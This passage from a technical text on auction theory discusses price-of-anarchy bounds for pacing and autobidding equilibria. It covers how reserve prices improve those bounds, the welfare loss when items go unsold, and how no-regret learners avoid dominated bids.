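*Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, 2026) proves that deciding whether such a game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. When pure equilibria exist, the price of anarchy is exactly 1.58, and in the worst case even the best one falls short of the optimum by this factor. With separate bids, pure equilibria would be optimal.

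Kroll and colleagues proved the same bound of 1.58 for coarse correlated equilibria. The usual random bid for a single item is the bidder's value times a random multiplier, whose distribution doesn't depend on the value. A bidder can therefore draw one multiplier and use it for every item. Winning extra items does no harm, because each costs less than it is worth. With budgets the bound rises to 2.19, and in that case it is exact even for mixed equilibria.

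Value maximisers without budgets reach the optimum when each uses one multiplier for all its bids, but the price of anarchy is 2 when they can scale bids separately. *Autobidder's Dilemma*, by Deng, Mao and colleagues, starts from this contrast. A multiplier of 1 never costs a value maximiser more than the value it wins, so if the bidder with the highest value for a slot were losing it, that bidder could raise its multiplier to 1 and win. This result no longer holds with budgets, and according to Kroll and colleagues, the loss can then grow in proportion to the number of bidders.

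### Reserve prices

Let $v_j$ be the highest value that any bidder has for item $j$, and let $r_j$ be its reserve price. (For fractionally subadditive bidders, we use the additive valuations from the smoothness proof.) The quality of the reserves is the smallest ratio

$$\eta = \min_j \frac{r_j}{v_j}.$$

We assume that every reserve is below $v_j$. Otherwise valuable items might never sell, and the loss could be unlimited.

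Consider a utility maximiser with the highest value $v$ for an item whose reserve is $\eta v$. Bids below the reserve never win, so the smoothness switch can leave them out. It uses the same density as before, $1/(v-x)$, but starts at $\eta v$ and ends at $\gamma v$. The probabilities add up to 1 if

$$\ln\frac{1-\eta}{1-\gamma} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma = 1 - \frac{1-\eta}{e}.$$

Suppose the item currently sells at a price $p$. This price is at least the reserve and at least the highest rival bid, so every bid above $p$ would win. By the same calculation as without a reserve, the switch earns at least $\gamma v - p$. The auction is therefore $(\gamma, 1)$-smooth, and the price of anarchy is at most

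$$\frac1\gamma = \frac{e}{e-1+\eta}.$$

For value maximisers, a uniform bid between $\eta v$ and $v$ gives $\lambda = \mu = 1/(1-\eta)$ and a bound of $1 + (1-\eta) = 2 - \eta$. Both bounds are exact. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also give a bound for mixes of the two types, and this bound holds with budgets.

| Quality $\eta$ | Utility maximisers | Value maximisers | Both types |
|---|---|---|---|
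| 0 | 1.58 | 2 | 2.19 |
| 0.25 | 1.38 | 1.75 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.5 | 1.63 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.33 |

Reserves help with value maximisers by taking money that these players could otherwise waste. Suppose Vera values slot B at 100 and must now pay a reserve of 50 for it instead of getting it for free. Her ROI constraint then leaves her only 50 to spend on shutting Victor out of slot A. She can still do so if slot A is worth 49 to him, but the optimum is then 149 instead of 199, compared with her value of 100.

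A seller has to estimate values to set good reserves. Santiago Balseiro and colleagues therefore interpret a reserve as a prediction of the highest value, which a platform could learn from past auctions. Suppose its predictions are always within 10% of the truth. If the platform divides each one by slightly more than 1.1, every reserve is below the highest value and $\eta$ is about 0.82. The bounds are then 1.07 for utility maximisers and 1.18 for value maximisers. But because $\eta$ is the smallest ratio, a single auction without a useful prediction brings back the bounds for $\eta = 0$.

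### When an item doesn't sell

All these bounds assume that every item sells in every outcome that can occur at the equilibrium. If an item doesn't sell, its price in the smoothness inequality is 0, but a bidder who switches would still have to pay at least the reserve.

Suppose an item is worth 10 to Alice and 5 to Carl, and the reserve is 5. A mediator tells both to bid 5 with probability 37%, and otherwise to make the same random bid between 5 and 8.16. Carl wins when the bid is 5, and Alice wins otherwise. With the right distribution of bids, Alice earns 1.84 on average, which is the most that any fixed bid would earn her. Average welfare is 8.16, while the optimum is 10, so the loss is a factor of 1.23, the worst case for $\eta = 0.5$.

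Suppose the mediator instead tells both to bid 0 whenever it would have told them to bid 5. The item then goes unsold 37% of the time. Alice still earns 1.84, and always bidding 5 would earn her the same, so this too is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Welfare falls to 6.32, again a loss of a factor of 1.58. The same construction works for any $\eta$, so without the assumption that every item sells, better reserves don't improve the guarantee.

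The second outcome isn't a correlated equilibrium because when the mediator tells Alice to bid 0, she can infer that Carl will also bid 0, and would rather bid 5. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that if bidders have additive valuations and no budgets, all items sell in every correlated equilibrium.

With submodular valuations, even a pure equilibrium can leave an item unsold. Suppose Alice needs only one of two items and values A at 100 and B at 2. Bob values B at 0.5 and doesn't want A. The reserves are 99 for A and 0.4 for B. Alice would gain 1 by buying A, but gains 1.5 by outbidding Bob for B at a price of about 0.5. A goes unsold, and welfare is 2 instead of 100.5. The ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare can grow without limit as A's reserve approaches 100 if Alice's and Bob's values for B shrink too.

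For a single item, learning can rule out the bad equilibria. Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan studied "mean-based" no-regret algorithms, which rarely choose a bid that has done clearly worse than another so far. They showed in 2022 that if two such learners converge in a repeated auction, neither ends up using a weakly dominated bid. A bid is weakly dominated if another bid never does worse, and sometimes does better, against the bids the rival still uses. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues extended this result to auctions with a reserve price and bidders with any payment sensitivities.

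It follows that the item always sells, because Alice never bids below the reserve. Such a bid is weakly dominated, since it always earns her 0, while a bid of exactly 5 never loses money and earns a profit whenever Carl bids less. The bounds with reserve prices therefore apply to the equilibrium that the learners reach, provided that they converge and never bid above their values.
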